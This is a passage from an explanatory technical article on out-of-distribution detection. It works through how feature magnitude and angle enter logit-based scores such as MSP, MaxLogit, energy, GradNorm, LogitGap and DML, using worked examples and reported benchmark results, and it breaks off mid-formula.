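# Feature magnitude as classifier confidence in out-of-distribution detection

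## What are feature magnitude, logits and out-of-distribution scores?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives an input that differs from its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier always returns one of the labels it was trained on. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of vehicle and animal will return one of those ten labels for a house number or random noise, often with high probability. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a driving system that was trained on images of cars and pedestrians and then encounters a kangaroo. An OOD detector computes a score for each input, and if the score is too low, the system can hand the input to a person or take a cautious action.

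Feature magnitude, the length of the vector that a network computes just before it scores the classes, is one candidate measure of a classifier's confidence. It takes almost no extra computation to obtain, and the most common detection scores already depend on it. It is less settled how far it can be treated as confidence.

### Features, weights and logits

Most deep classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z$, the activations of the last hidden (or penultimate) layer. A linear layer then turns $z$ into $K$ numbers, one for each class:

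$$f_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$, $b_k$ is a constant called the bias, and $f_k$ is the class's logit. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

Feature magnitude, or the feature norm, means the L2 length of $z$ unless the text specifies L1. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of squared activations, and the L1 length is the sum of their absolute values. For $z = (3, 0, 4)$, the L2 length is 5 and the L1 length is 7. The zero is an inactive unit, which is common in networks whose activation function replaces negative values with zero. The logit norm is the length of the vector $(f_1, \dots, f_K)$. Every logit depends on the length of $z$ because it includes a dot product with $z$, which equals the two vectors' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them.

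The logits do not use all of $z$, however. In a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, $z$ has 2,048 entries. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 weight vectors, which span at most 1,000 of those 2,048 dimensions. Any part of $z$ outside their span adds to the feature length but leaves every logit unchanged. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot, because a score built only from the logits will miss an unfamiliar image that resembles a known class closely enough to produce confident logits. It proposes a detector that also scores the part of $z$ the logits leave out.

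### Score, threshold and error rates

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, state the rule in this form, with higher scores for more familiar inputs. Some papers reverse the sign. In practice the threshold has to be set using ID data, because nobody can collect the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet in advance.

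Two metrics measure how well a score separates ID inputs from OOD inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that are wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

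Suppose 20 ID inputs score 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 30, and five OOD inputs score 2, 5, 8, 14.5 and 20.5. These form 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. All 20 ID inputs score above the three lowest OOD inputs, 16 score above 14.5, and ten score above 20.5. The ID input scores higher in 86 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 86%. A threshold of 12 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs but also two of the five OOD inputs, which makes the FPR95 40%. If the highest OOD score were 12.5 instead of 20.5, the AUROC would rise to 94% but the FPR95 would stay at 40%. A method can therefore improve one metric without changing the other.

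Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as the "positive" group, and the choice changes the FPR95. It doesn't change the AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If OOD inputs are the positives, the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and the FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, which is 50% in the example above. Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every correct one, however good its AUROC.

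### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers usually build a test by taking one whole dataset as ID and other datasets, with no classes in common, as OOD. A change of class is called a semantic shift, and a change of appearance within a known class is called a covariate shift. A covariate shift does not make an input OOD in the sense used here, so a blurry photo of a dog is still ID if dog is a known class. The commonly used dataset groupings come from the benchmark described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

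| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, small colour images) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, small colour images) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes, larger photographs) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Places365 contains scenes, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes, because a detector that correctly accepted them would have been marked wrong.

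The near and far labels do not mean quite the same thing throughout. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD images also look different, as a house number looks different from a photograph of a frog. That distinction is hard to draw for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. The lower scores on ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore partly a result of how the sets were sorted.

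The figures that follow depend a good deal on the choice of test set. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The category of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the pairing of model and detector explained another 21%, much more than the choice of detector alone. They found no detector that was best everywhere.

### MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score

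Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The softmax function turns the logits into $K$ positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

and the MSP is the largest of them. As a literal probability it is poor. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of MNIST digits, its average top probability was 91%. Yet the MSP still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score higher still. Detection depends only on the ranking of inputs, so a score can be badly wrong as a probability and useful as a detector.

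Softmax probabilities sum to one, so a second strong class lowers the MSP even when the image is familiar. For example, an ImageNet network may give similar probabilities to two dog breeds that look alike, and the MSP for a sharp photograph of a dog then falls to about a half. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) used this argument to support MaxLogit, the largest logit before normalisation, $\max_k f_k$, which a second strong class cannot lower. Later measurements by Krumpl and colleagues also suggest that the MSP flags many images because they are hard to classify. It separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID images with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ID images with only 67.7%.

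The energy score also works from the raw logits, but it uses all of them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k/T}.$$

$T$ is a temperature, usually 1. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) define energy with a minus sign in front, so familiar inputs have low energy. The formula here omits the minus sign, so higher scores mean more familiar inputs. It is a smoothed maximum of the logits and exceeds MaxLogit by at most $T \log K$, which is about 6.9 for ImageNet at $T = 1$.

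Three made-up inputs to a three-class network show how the scores differ (with $T = 1$):

| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 5 | 0.997 | 12 | 12.00 |
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 12, 12, 5 | 0.500 | 12 | 12.69 |

Subtracting 4 from every logit, the only difference between the top two rows, leaves the MSP unchanged and lowers both MaxLogit and energy by 4. In the bottom row two classes tie, which halves the MSP and slightly raises the energy. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the MSP equals MaxLogit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues base their criticism of the MSP on this relation, because MaxLogit and energy both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other discards part of the signal. In their example, one network gave a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and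 7.11.

How much logit-based scores improve on the MSP depends on the test. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found that energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9% and lowered it on SVHN and Textures. Hendrycks and colleagues found that MaxLogit barely raised AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 90.08% to 90.22%, but raised it from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365. However, three of the five OOD sets in the Places365 test were synthetic noise or blobs, and on the one made of real scenes the gain was three points. On ImageNet, they reported that mean AUROC rose from 85.2% to 87.2%, but the five results printed beside those means average 84.6% and 85.2%, so the gain may be under one point.

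Zhang and colleagues later compared all three scores on one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with natural images as the OOD data. On far-OOD sets, the MSP had an AUROC of 85.2%, compared with 89.6% for MaxLogit and 89.5% for energy. On near-OOD sets, the three were nearly equal, at 76.0%, 76.5% and 75.9%. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD data, the MSP did slightly better than the other two. The raw logits therefore improve detection mainly when there are many classes and the OOD images are clearly different from the training images.

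### Short features and equal weights

Trained networks often give OOD inputs shorter feature vectors than ID inputs. Dhamija, Günther and Boult observed this in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) when they fed Devanagari characters to a network trained only on MNIST digits, though their plots show a good deal of overlap in length. If the last layer has no biases and $z$ is zero, all logits are zero and every class gets probability $1/K$, so the network is undecided. A network can also be undecided when $z$ is long, since a $z$ at right angles to every $w_k$ gives the same probabilities.

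Later work has found the same pattern. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, spread and maximum of the activations are all higher for ID inputs in most feature channels. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) credit Dhamija and colleagues with first using feature length for out-of-distribution detection. Their own explanation is that the length is the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network.

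Arguments about feature length often assume that the class weights $w_k$ are equally long, usually citing neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, used training sets with the same number of examples in every class and kept training image classifiers after their training error had reached zero. The features of each class drew together around their mean, the class means (measured from the overall mean) approached equal length and equal spacing, and the weight vectors lined up with those means, so they also became nearly equal in length. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that features can collapse on the training images without doing so on test images. This weakens any claim that new inputs will land close to a class mean, but it does not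 affect the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

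## How does feature magnitude enter the maximum-logit, energy and softmax scores?

Write $r$ for the feature norm $\|z\|$ and $\theta_k$ for the angle between $z$ and the weight vector of class $k$. Each logit then becomes

$$f_k = \|w_k\| \, r \cos\theta_k + b_k.$$

Each score computed from the logits responds to $r$ in its own way.

Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop the bias and treat all the weight vectors as equally long. The largest logit is then a constant times two quantities that vary from input to input:

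$$\text{MaxLogit} = \|w\| \cdot r \cdot \max_k \cos\theta_k.$$

If all class weights have the same length and there are no bias terms, the maximum logit is that length times the feature norm $r$, called MaxNorm, times the largest cosine, called MaxCosine. When the largest cosine is positive, taking the logarithm gives $\log r + \log \max_k \cos\theta_k$ plus a constant, and the ranking of inputs stays the same. MaxLogit therefore gives equal weight to a proportional change in either factor, so an input with half the cosine gets the same score if its feature vector is twice as long. Suppose the weights have length 2 and the threshold is 15. A feature vector of length 10 needs a cosine of at least 0.75 to pass, and one of length 20 needs only 0.375. One of length 5 can't pass, because it would need a cosine of 1.5.

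### Lengthening the feature vector in a fixed direction

To isolate the effect of length, we fix the direction of $z$ and vary $r$. If we leave out the biases for now, the logits are $f_k = r g_k$, where $g_k = \|w_k\| \cos\theta_k$ depends only on the direction.

MaxLogit is then $r$ times the largest $g_k$, so it rises with $r$ if some $g_k$ is positive. If the class weights are centred, meaning that they sum to zero, the $g_k$ also sum to zero, and at least one is positive unless the feature direction is at right angles to every weight. Ordinary training pushes the weights towards this centred state. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - 1)z$ for the true class and $p_k z$ for every other class. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent on the loss never moves the average weight vector, and weight decay (the usual penalty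 on large weights) shrinks it towards zero.

For the energy score, differentiate $T \log \sum_k e^{r g_k / T}$ with respect to $r$:

$$\frac{dS_{\text{energy}}}{dr} = \sum_k p_k g_k,$$

where $p_k$ are the softmax probabilities at temperature $T$. The slope is an average of the $g_k$, weighted by the current probabilities. Differentiating again gives the variance of the $g_k$ under those same weights, divided by $T$. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls as $r$ grows. It starts at the plain mean of the $g_k$, since all classes are equally probable at $r = 0$, and climbs towards the largest $g_k$. With centred weights the starting slope is zero, so the energy score begins at $T \log K$ and never falls as the feature vector gets longer.

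The limit of $T \log K$ on the gap between energy and MaxLogit comes from the sum $\sum_k e^{f_k/T}$, which is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times that term:

$$\max_k f_k \;\le\; S_{\text{energy}} \;\le\; \max_k f_k + T \log K.$$

Energy reaches the upper bound exactly when all the logits are equal. If $m$ classes tie for the largest logit and the rest are far below, energy exceeds MaxLogit by about $T \log m$. So energy is roughly MaxLogit plus a bonus for ties, and the bonus stays bounded however large the norm of $z$ becomes.

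The MSP has a different shape. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest term gives

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-r (g_{\max} - g_j)/T}}.$$

As $r$ grows, the denominator terms for classes behind the leader shrink and the rest stay constant. The MSP therefore rises from $1/K$ at $r = 0$ towards 1 if one class leads, or towards $1/m$ if $m$ classes tie for the lead. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 keeps the predicted class and never lowers its probability. Training can therefore reduce the loss on a correctly classified example just by scaling up its logits.

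### Three inputs compared

In this example, three classes have weight vectors of length 2 that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Neural collapse would produce this arrangement, in which the weights are centred. There are no biases and $T = 1$. The familiar input has a feature vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with the first class's weight vector. Input A's feature vector points in the same direction but has length 3. Input B's has length 20 and lies halfway between the weight vectors of the first two classes.

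| Input | Length | Logits | MaxLogit | Energy | MSP | MaxCosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 16, 2.39, −18.39 | 16 | 16.00 | 1.000 | 0.8 |
| A | 3 | 4.8, 0.72, −5.52 | 4.8 | 4.82 | 0.983 | 0.8 |
| B | 20 | 20, 20, −40 | 20 | 20.69 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

If each threshold is three quarters of the familiar input's score (12 for MaxLogit and energy, 0.75 for the MSP and 0.6 for MaxCosine), MaxLogit and energy reject A and accept B, while the MSP and MaxCosine do the reverse. MaxCosine can't separate A from the familiar input at any threshold, because the two have the same direction and so the same score. MaxLogit can't reject B without also rejecting the familiar input, because B's length more than makes up for its worse angle and gives it the higher score.

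With the MSP, however, a threshold of 0.99 would reject both. Whether a detector could use a threshold that high depends on the ID data. The threshold must accept 95% of ID images, so it has to be much lower if many of them show an object that resembles two classes, like the dog breeds mentioned earlier.

It is easy to conclude from the table that softmax has thrown the length away, since 1.000 and 0.983 both look like near-certainty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, write that softmax discards the norm of the logits. That overstates the loss. Apply to the MSP the function $-\log(1/x - 1)$, which is increasing and so leaves the ranking alone, and the result is

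$$\max_k f_k - \log \sum_{j \ne \max} e^{f_j},$$

the lead of the top logit over a smoothed maximum of the others. For the three inputs this lead is 13.6, 4.1 and 0. The difference in length between the familiar input and A is still there, and a ranking metric such as AUROC will register it. What softmax does discard is any amount added equally to all the logits. There is also a practical loss: in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17, and all inputs beyond that point tie.

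The three-class example exaggerates the effect of length alone. With three weights in a plane, no direction is more than 60 degrees from the nearest weight, so MaxCosine never falls below 0.5 and any feature vector longer than 12 passes the MaxLogit threshold. With $K$ equally spaced weights, a vector pointing directly away from one of them has a cosine of only $1/(K-1)$ with each of the others. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes this is about 0.001, so length alone would not carry such an input over the threshold. However, an input halfway between two of the 1,000 classes has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which is higher than in the three-class example.

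The scores differ much less on real networks than on A and B. *CORE* reports average AUROCs of 79.2% for the MSP, 80.6% for energy and 81.0% for MaxLogit across five pairings of a network with an ID dataset.

### The part of the length that reaches the logits

So far the extra length has always pointed in a direction the classifier uses, and none of it has fallen in the blind spot outside the span of the class weights. To separate the two, split $z$ into $z_{\text{in}}$, the part inside the span, and $z_{\text{out}}$, the part at right angles to all the weights. Then

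$$w_k \cdot z = w_k \cdot z_{\text{in}} + w_k \cdot z_{\text{out}} = w_k \cdot z_{\text{in}}, \qquad \|z\|^2 = \|z_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|z_{\text{out}}\|^2.$$

Suppose the familiar input's feature vector gains a component of length 7.5 perpendicular to the plane of the weights. Its norm rises from 10 to 12.5 and its cosine with the first class falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The first class's logit stays at $2 \times 12.5 \times 0.64 = 16$ and the other logits don't change either, so MaxLogit, energy and the MSP stay the same. MaxNorm now rates the input as more familiar and MaxCosine rates it as less familiar, but the two changes cancel in the logit, which multiplies norm by cosine. Strictly, then, the length that affects a logit score is $\|z_{\text{in}}\|$.

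This also relates the feature norm to the logit norm, and the two are easy to confuse. If the weights are equally long and equally spaced and there are no biases, the logit norm is a constant times $\|z_{\text{in}}\|$. In the example, the constant is $\sqrt{6}$, and the three inputs have logit norms of 24.5, 7.3 and 49.0.

The number of feature dimensions that don't affect the logits depends on the network. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it is at least 502 of 512. A ViT-B/16 vision transformer has 768 features, so the weight vectors of a 1,000-class classifier can span the whole feature space, in which case $z_{\text{out}}$ is always zero.

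Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, used this to build images that a network can't tell apart. They added strong noise, chosen to fall outside the span, to an ordinary image, and the output of the network did not change. Their detection score is the share of the norm that lies inside the span,

$$\frac{\|z_{\text{in}}\|}{\|z\|},$$

which is 1 for the original familiar input and 0.8 for the lengthened one. They added a term to the training loss that made this share small for training data, so that a high share would be normal only for inputs unlike it, or so one might expect. Their own detection rule goes the other way and treats a low share as the sign of an outlier, and the description of the method does not resolve the conflict. The test was also a mild one. They trained small networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and treated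 the other five as unknown, but the features came from a network that had trained on all ten. Their score beat several dedicated outlier detectors and lost to three based on neighbours or angles.

Wang and colleagues computed the same ratio on an ImageNet network without retraining it. On texture images it reached an AUROC of 95.5%, higher than any score based on logits or softmax. It did worse on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, which they attribute to the ratio containing no information about which class an input resembles.

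Their own detector, ViM, combines the two kinds of information. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and takes the residual, the part of $z$ outside those directions. It scales the residual's length by a constant $\alpha$ so that on training data it averages the same as the largest logit, and treats the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. The softmax probability of that class is the score. An increasing function turns it into

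$$\alpha \, \|z_{\text{residual}}\| - \log \sum_k e^{f_k},$$

where higher means less familiar. The second term is the energy score at $T = 1$. So in ViM, length counts as evidence of familiarity if it raises the energy and as evidence of unfamiliarity if it lies in the residual. The plain feature norm adds both kinds together. On a large convolutional network called BiT, with ImageNet as the ID data, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets, and the best of the other detectors had 86.6%.

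*CORE* splits the feature vector more narrowly, removing only the component along the weight of the predicted class. This matters when reading its claim that logit scores miss the residual. For the familiar input, with the first weight along the horizontal axis, $z = (8, 6)$ and the residual is $(0, 6)$, which lies entirely inside the span. It adds 10.39 to the second logit and subtracts 10.39 from the third, so both energy and the MSP depend on it. Only MaxLogit is unaffected by a residual of this kind, and only while the predicted class stays the same.

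### Biases and unequal weights

Most real classifiers have biases, which Wang and colleagues remove by moving the origin of the feature space to a point $o$ chosen so that $f_k = w_k \cdot (z - o)$. This formula is exact if the weight vectors are linearly independent. If their only dependence is that they sum to zero, the logits may all differ from the formula by the same constant, which doesn't change any ranking. With more classes than features, $o$ generally gives only the best approximation to the logits. The results above then apply to the distance from $o$, not to the feature norm, which is the distance from zero.

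The difference can be large for short feature vectors. Give the three classes in the example biases of 2, −1 and −1. A feature vector of length zero now has logits of 2, −1 and −1 and an MSP of 0.91, where without biases it would have been 0.33. Lengthen it in the direction of the second class:

| Length | Logits | MaxLogit | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 2 | 2.09 | 0.91 |
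| 1 | 1, 1, −2 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −1, 5, −4 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.997 |

All three scores fall before they rise as the feature magnitude grows, because the first class starts with the largest logit due to its bias, and another class has to overtake it. The slope of the energy score still never decreases, but it now starts from an average of the $g_k$ weighted by the biases, and this average can be negative. A short feature vector therefore indicates an uncertain prediction only if the biases are small compared with the logits of typical inputs.

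Unequal weight norms also distort the scores. If the second class in the example had a weight of length 3, input B would have logits of 20, 30 and −40. Its MSP would rise from 0.5 to above 0.999 and its MaxLogit from 20 to 30, but its MaxCosine would still be 0.5 because its direction is still halfway between the two classes. Zhang and Xiang assume equal weight norms on the grounds that training converges. The neural-collapse evidence came from balanced training sets, so the assumption is less safe for a network trained on a few common classes and many rare ones.

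### GradNorm

A detector called GradNorm appears at first to have nothing to do with feature length. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measure how strongly an input would push on the weights of the last layer if the network had to predict every class with equal probability. They compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the uniform distribution and the softmax output:

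$$D = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \log p_k - \log K.$$

The score is the L1 norm of the gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights. Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_k} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

The logit $f_k$ depends on the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $k$ through the product of that weight and $z_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is $z_i (p_k - 1/K)/T$. Every entry of the gradient matrix is thus a feature times an output term, and the sum of the absolute values factorises:

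$$\text{GradNorm} = \frac{1}{T} \, \|z\|_1 \, \sum_k \left| p_k - \frac{1}{K} \right|.$$

The first factor is the L1 feature norm. The second is the summed distance of the softmax output from uniform, which is zero when the output is uniform and $2(1 - 1/K)$ when all the probability is on one of the $K$ classes. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, point out that this distance is twice the total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Neither factor requires computing a gradient.

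As $z$ gets longer in a fixed direction, GradNorm's first factor, the L1 norm of $z$, grows in proportion, and the second never falls if there are no biases. Once the softmax output is close to certain, the second factor is near its maximum, so GradNorm is roughly the L1 norm times a constant.

In the three-class example, with the first weight along the horizontal axis, the L1 norms are 14 for the familiar input, 4.2 for A and 27.3 for B. The output factors are 1.33, 1.30 and 0.67, so GradNorm is 18.7, 5.5 and 18.2. Like MaxLogit, GradNorm rejects A, but it puts B just below the familiar input, whereas MaxLogit puts it above. These figures depend on the choice of axes because the L1 norm, unlike the L2 norm, changes when the feature space rotates. If the axes were rotated so that B lay along one, GradNorm would be 13.3 for B and 17.5 for the familiar input, although all the logits would be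 the same.

The same factorisation explains why the target distribution matters. Huang and colleagues also tested the predicted class as the target. The output terms then sum to $2(1 - \text{MSP})$, so the score becomes the feature norm times a quantity that is small for confident predictions. ID inputs tend to have long features and confident predictions, so the first factor raises their scores while the second lowers them. The ID and OOD scores overlapped heavily, and on scene images from the SUN dataset FPR95 was 48 points higher than with the uniform target.

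With the uniform target, multiplying the two factors helped in GradNorm's main test, on an ImageNet network with four OOD sets. Average AUROC was 74.7% for the L1 norm of the features alone, 81.7% for the output factor alone and 86.3% for their product, which is the GradNorm score. Igoe and colleagues found the opposite on six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the output factor alone reached 93.5% and GradNorm 90.6%. Results varied by several points between pairings, so this second comparison suggests, at best, that including the feature norm does not always help.

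### Scores built on differences between logits

A score based on differences between logits ignores any amount added equally to all of them, as the MSP does, but it does not pass through softmax. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose one called LogitGap. Sort the logits from largest to smallest, $f_{(1)} \ge f_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and take the largest minus the mean of the next few:

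$$\text{LogitGap}_N = f_{(1)} - \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} f_{(j)}.$$

Without biases, every term is proportional to the length $r$ of $z$, so the score is $r$ times a gap that depends only on the direction of $z$.

The choice of $N$ determines what LogitGap measures. With $N = K$, centred weights and no biases, the other logits sum to $-f_{(1)}$, so LogitGap is exactly $K/(K-1)$ times MaxLogit and ranks inputs identically. In the example, the familiar input, A and B score 24, 7.2 and 30, so B still ranks highest. With $N = 2$, LogitGap is the largest logit minus the second largest. The scores become 13.6, 4.1 and 0, which puts both A and B well below the familiar input.

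The temperature of the MSP has much the same effect. Softmax depends on $r$ and $T$ only through $r/T$, so raising the temperature is equivalent to shortening every feature vector by the same factor. At a low temperature the MSP ranks inputs by the lead over the second class. At a very high one it is close to $1/K$ plus a small multiple of the gap between the top logit and the mean, and so it ranks inputs as LogitGap does with $N = K$. The three inputs move accordingly:

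| Temperature | MSP, familiar | MSP, A | MSP, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.392 |

At $T = 100$ the MSP makes the same mistake as MaxLogit and ranks B first.

Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap has an FPR95 no higher than that of the MSP if the temperature is above $2(K-1)$. For ImageNet, this threshold is nearly 2,000, and at such temperatures the two scores rank inputs in almost the same order. The theorem does not cover the usual $T = 1$, where the evidence for LogitGap is experimental.

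LogitGap did modestly better in those experiments. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an average FPR95 of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the MSP and 48.2% for both MaxLogit and energy. The AUROCs were all between 89.8% and 90.6%. By default, Liang and colleagues set $N$ to 20% of the number of classes, which is two for CIFAR-10. This would explain why the results are closer to those of the MSP than to those of MaxLogit. Most of their other tests use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP scales its feature vectors to a fixed length before comparing them, so any gain from LogitGap there comes from the angles between the vectors.

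## How much of a logit score's detection power comes from magnitude, and how much from angle?

Zhang and Xiang tested the two factors of MaxLogit separately as detection scores. Their main network was a WRN-40-2, a 40-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over six far-OOD sets of textures, house numbers and scenes, MaxCosine had an AUROC of 81.78%, MaxNorm 56.93%, and MaxLogit, which multiplies them, 80.96%. Nearly all of the useful information on this network was therefore in the angle, since removing the norm raised the AUROC by 0.8 points and removing the cosine lowered it by 24.

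The 0.8 points may not come from the norm alone, because MaxCosine also drops the biases and the lengths of the class weights, which Zhang and Xiang assume to be equal. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that an OOD input can score highly because its predicted class has a long weight vector or a large bias. If the weights differed in length, part of MaxCosine's advantage would come from removing that difference.

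Zhang and Xiang also plot the average feature norm on CIFAR-100 during training. The OOD average stays below the ID test average throughout, which they take as a guarantee that MaxNorm works. But a gap between averages doesn't guarantee good detection if the norms in both groups vary widely, as MaxNorm's low AUROC on this dataset shows.

### Adding the two factors instead of multiplying them

Zhang and Xiang propose a score called DML (for "decoupling MaxLogit") that adds MaxCosine and MaxNorm with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, after dividing each by its sum over ID data:

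$$\text{DML} = \lambda \, \text{MaxCosine} + \text{MaxNorm}.$$

If an input's largest cosine is $1 + a$ times the ID average and its feature norm is $1 + b$ times the ID average, then, up to constants, DML is $\lambda a + b$ and MaxLogit is $a + b + ab$. At $\lambda = 1$ the two scores nearly agree for inputs close to the average, where $ab$ is small. A larger $\lambda$ makes a low cosine count for more than an equally low norm.

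They choose the $\lambda$ that best detects Gaussian noise, so the choice uses no real OOD images. But noise looks nothing like the photographs in the tests, and the best weight for noise may not suit them. On the CIFAR-100 network, DML had an AUROC of 82.34%, 1.4 points above MaxLogit and 0.6 above MaxCosine. Its FPR95 was slightly worse than MaxLogit's, at 74.0% against 73.1%. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the AUROC rose only from 86.6% to 87.3%, but the FPR95 fell from 61.2% to 54.7%.

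No single weight suits every test set. The tests include cropped and resized versions of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. DML's AUROC was five points lower than MaxLogit's on the cropped version and four points higher on the resized one. GradNorm, which includes the L1 feature norm as a factor, reached 90.7% on the cropped images and 34.2% on the resized ones.

### Training changes what the norm is worth

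Zhang and Xiang trained the same architecture with two other losses. Focal loss multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so the loss falls to a hundredth of its usual value at $p = 0.9$ and to a quarter at $p = 0.5$. Center loss adds a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and its class mean.

They also replaced the linear classifier with a cosine classifier, whose logits are 40 times the cosines. They explain the weak norm by saying that a linear classifier can reduce its loss by lengthening the feature vectors of easy examples, so training does less to improve the hard ones. With a cosine classifier, the cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on the length of $z$, so lengthening $z$ doesn't reduce it.

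| Classifier | Loss | MaxLogit | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | WFC | CFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cross-entropy | 80.96 | 81.78 | 56.93 | 3778 | 0.789 |
| Linear | Focal | 80.18 | 81.52 | 43.85 | 4115 | 0.75 |
| Linear | Center | 78.98 | 78.96 | 64.88 | 2106 | 0.69 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 82.53 | 84.14 | 76.39 | 396 | 0.618 |
| Cosine | Focal | 83.41 | 90.90 | 69.85 | 554 | 0.47 |
| Cosine | Center | 89.62 | 77.40 | 89.85 | 251 | 1.17 |

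The AUROC of MaxNorm ranges from 43.85%, where OOD images had longer feature vectors than in-distribution images more often than not, to 89.85%. All six networks have the same architecture and training data, and their classification accuracy is between 75.4% and 77.5%, so the usefulness of the norm depends heavily on choices that barely affect accuracy. The norm also works better when the cross-entropy loss does not depend on it. Zhang and Xiang must have put the norm back into the logits at test time, since MaxLogit and MaxCosine would otherwise rank inputs identically in the last three rows.

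The last two columns are measurements on the training features. WFC, for within-class feature convergence, is

$$\text{WFC} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{trace}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

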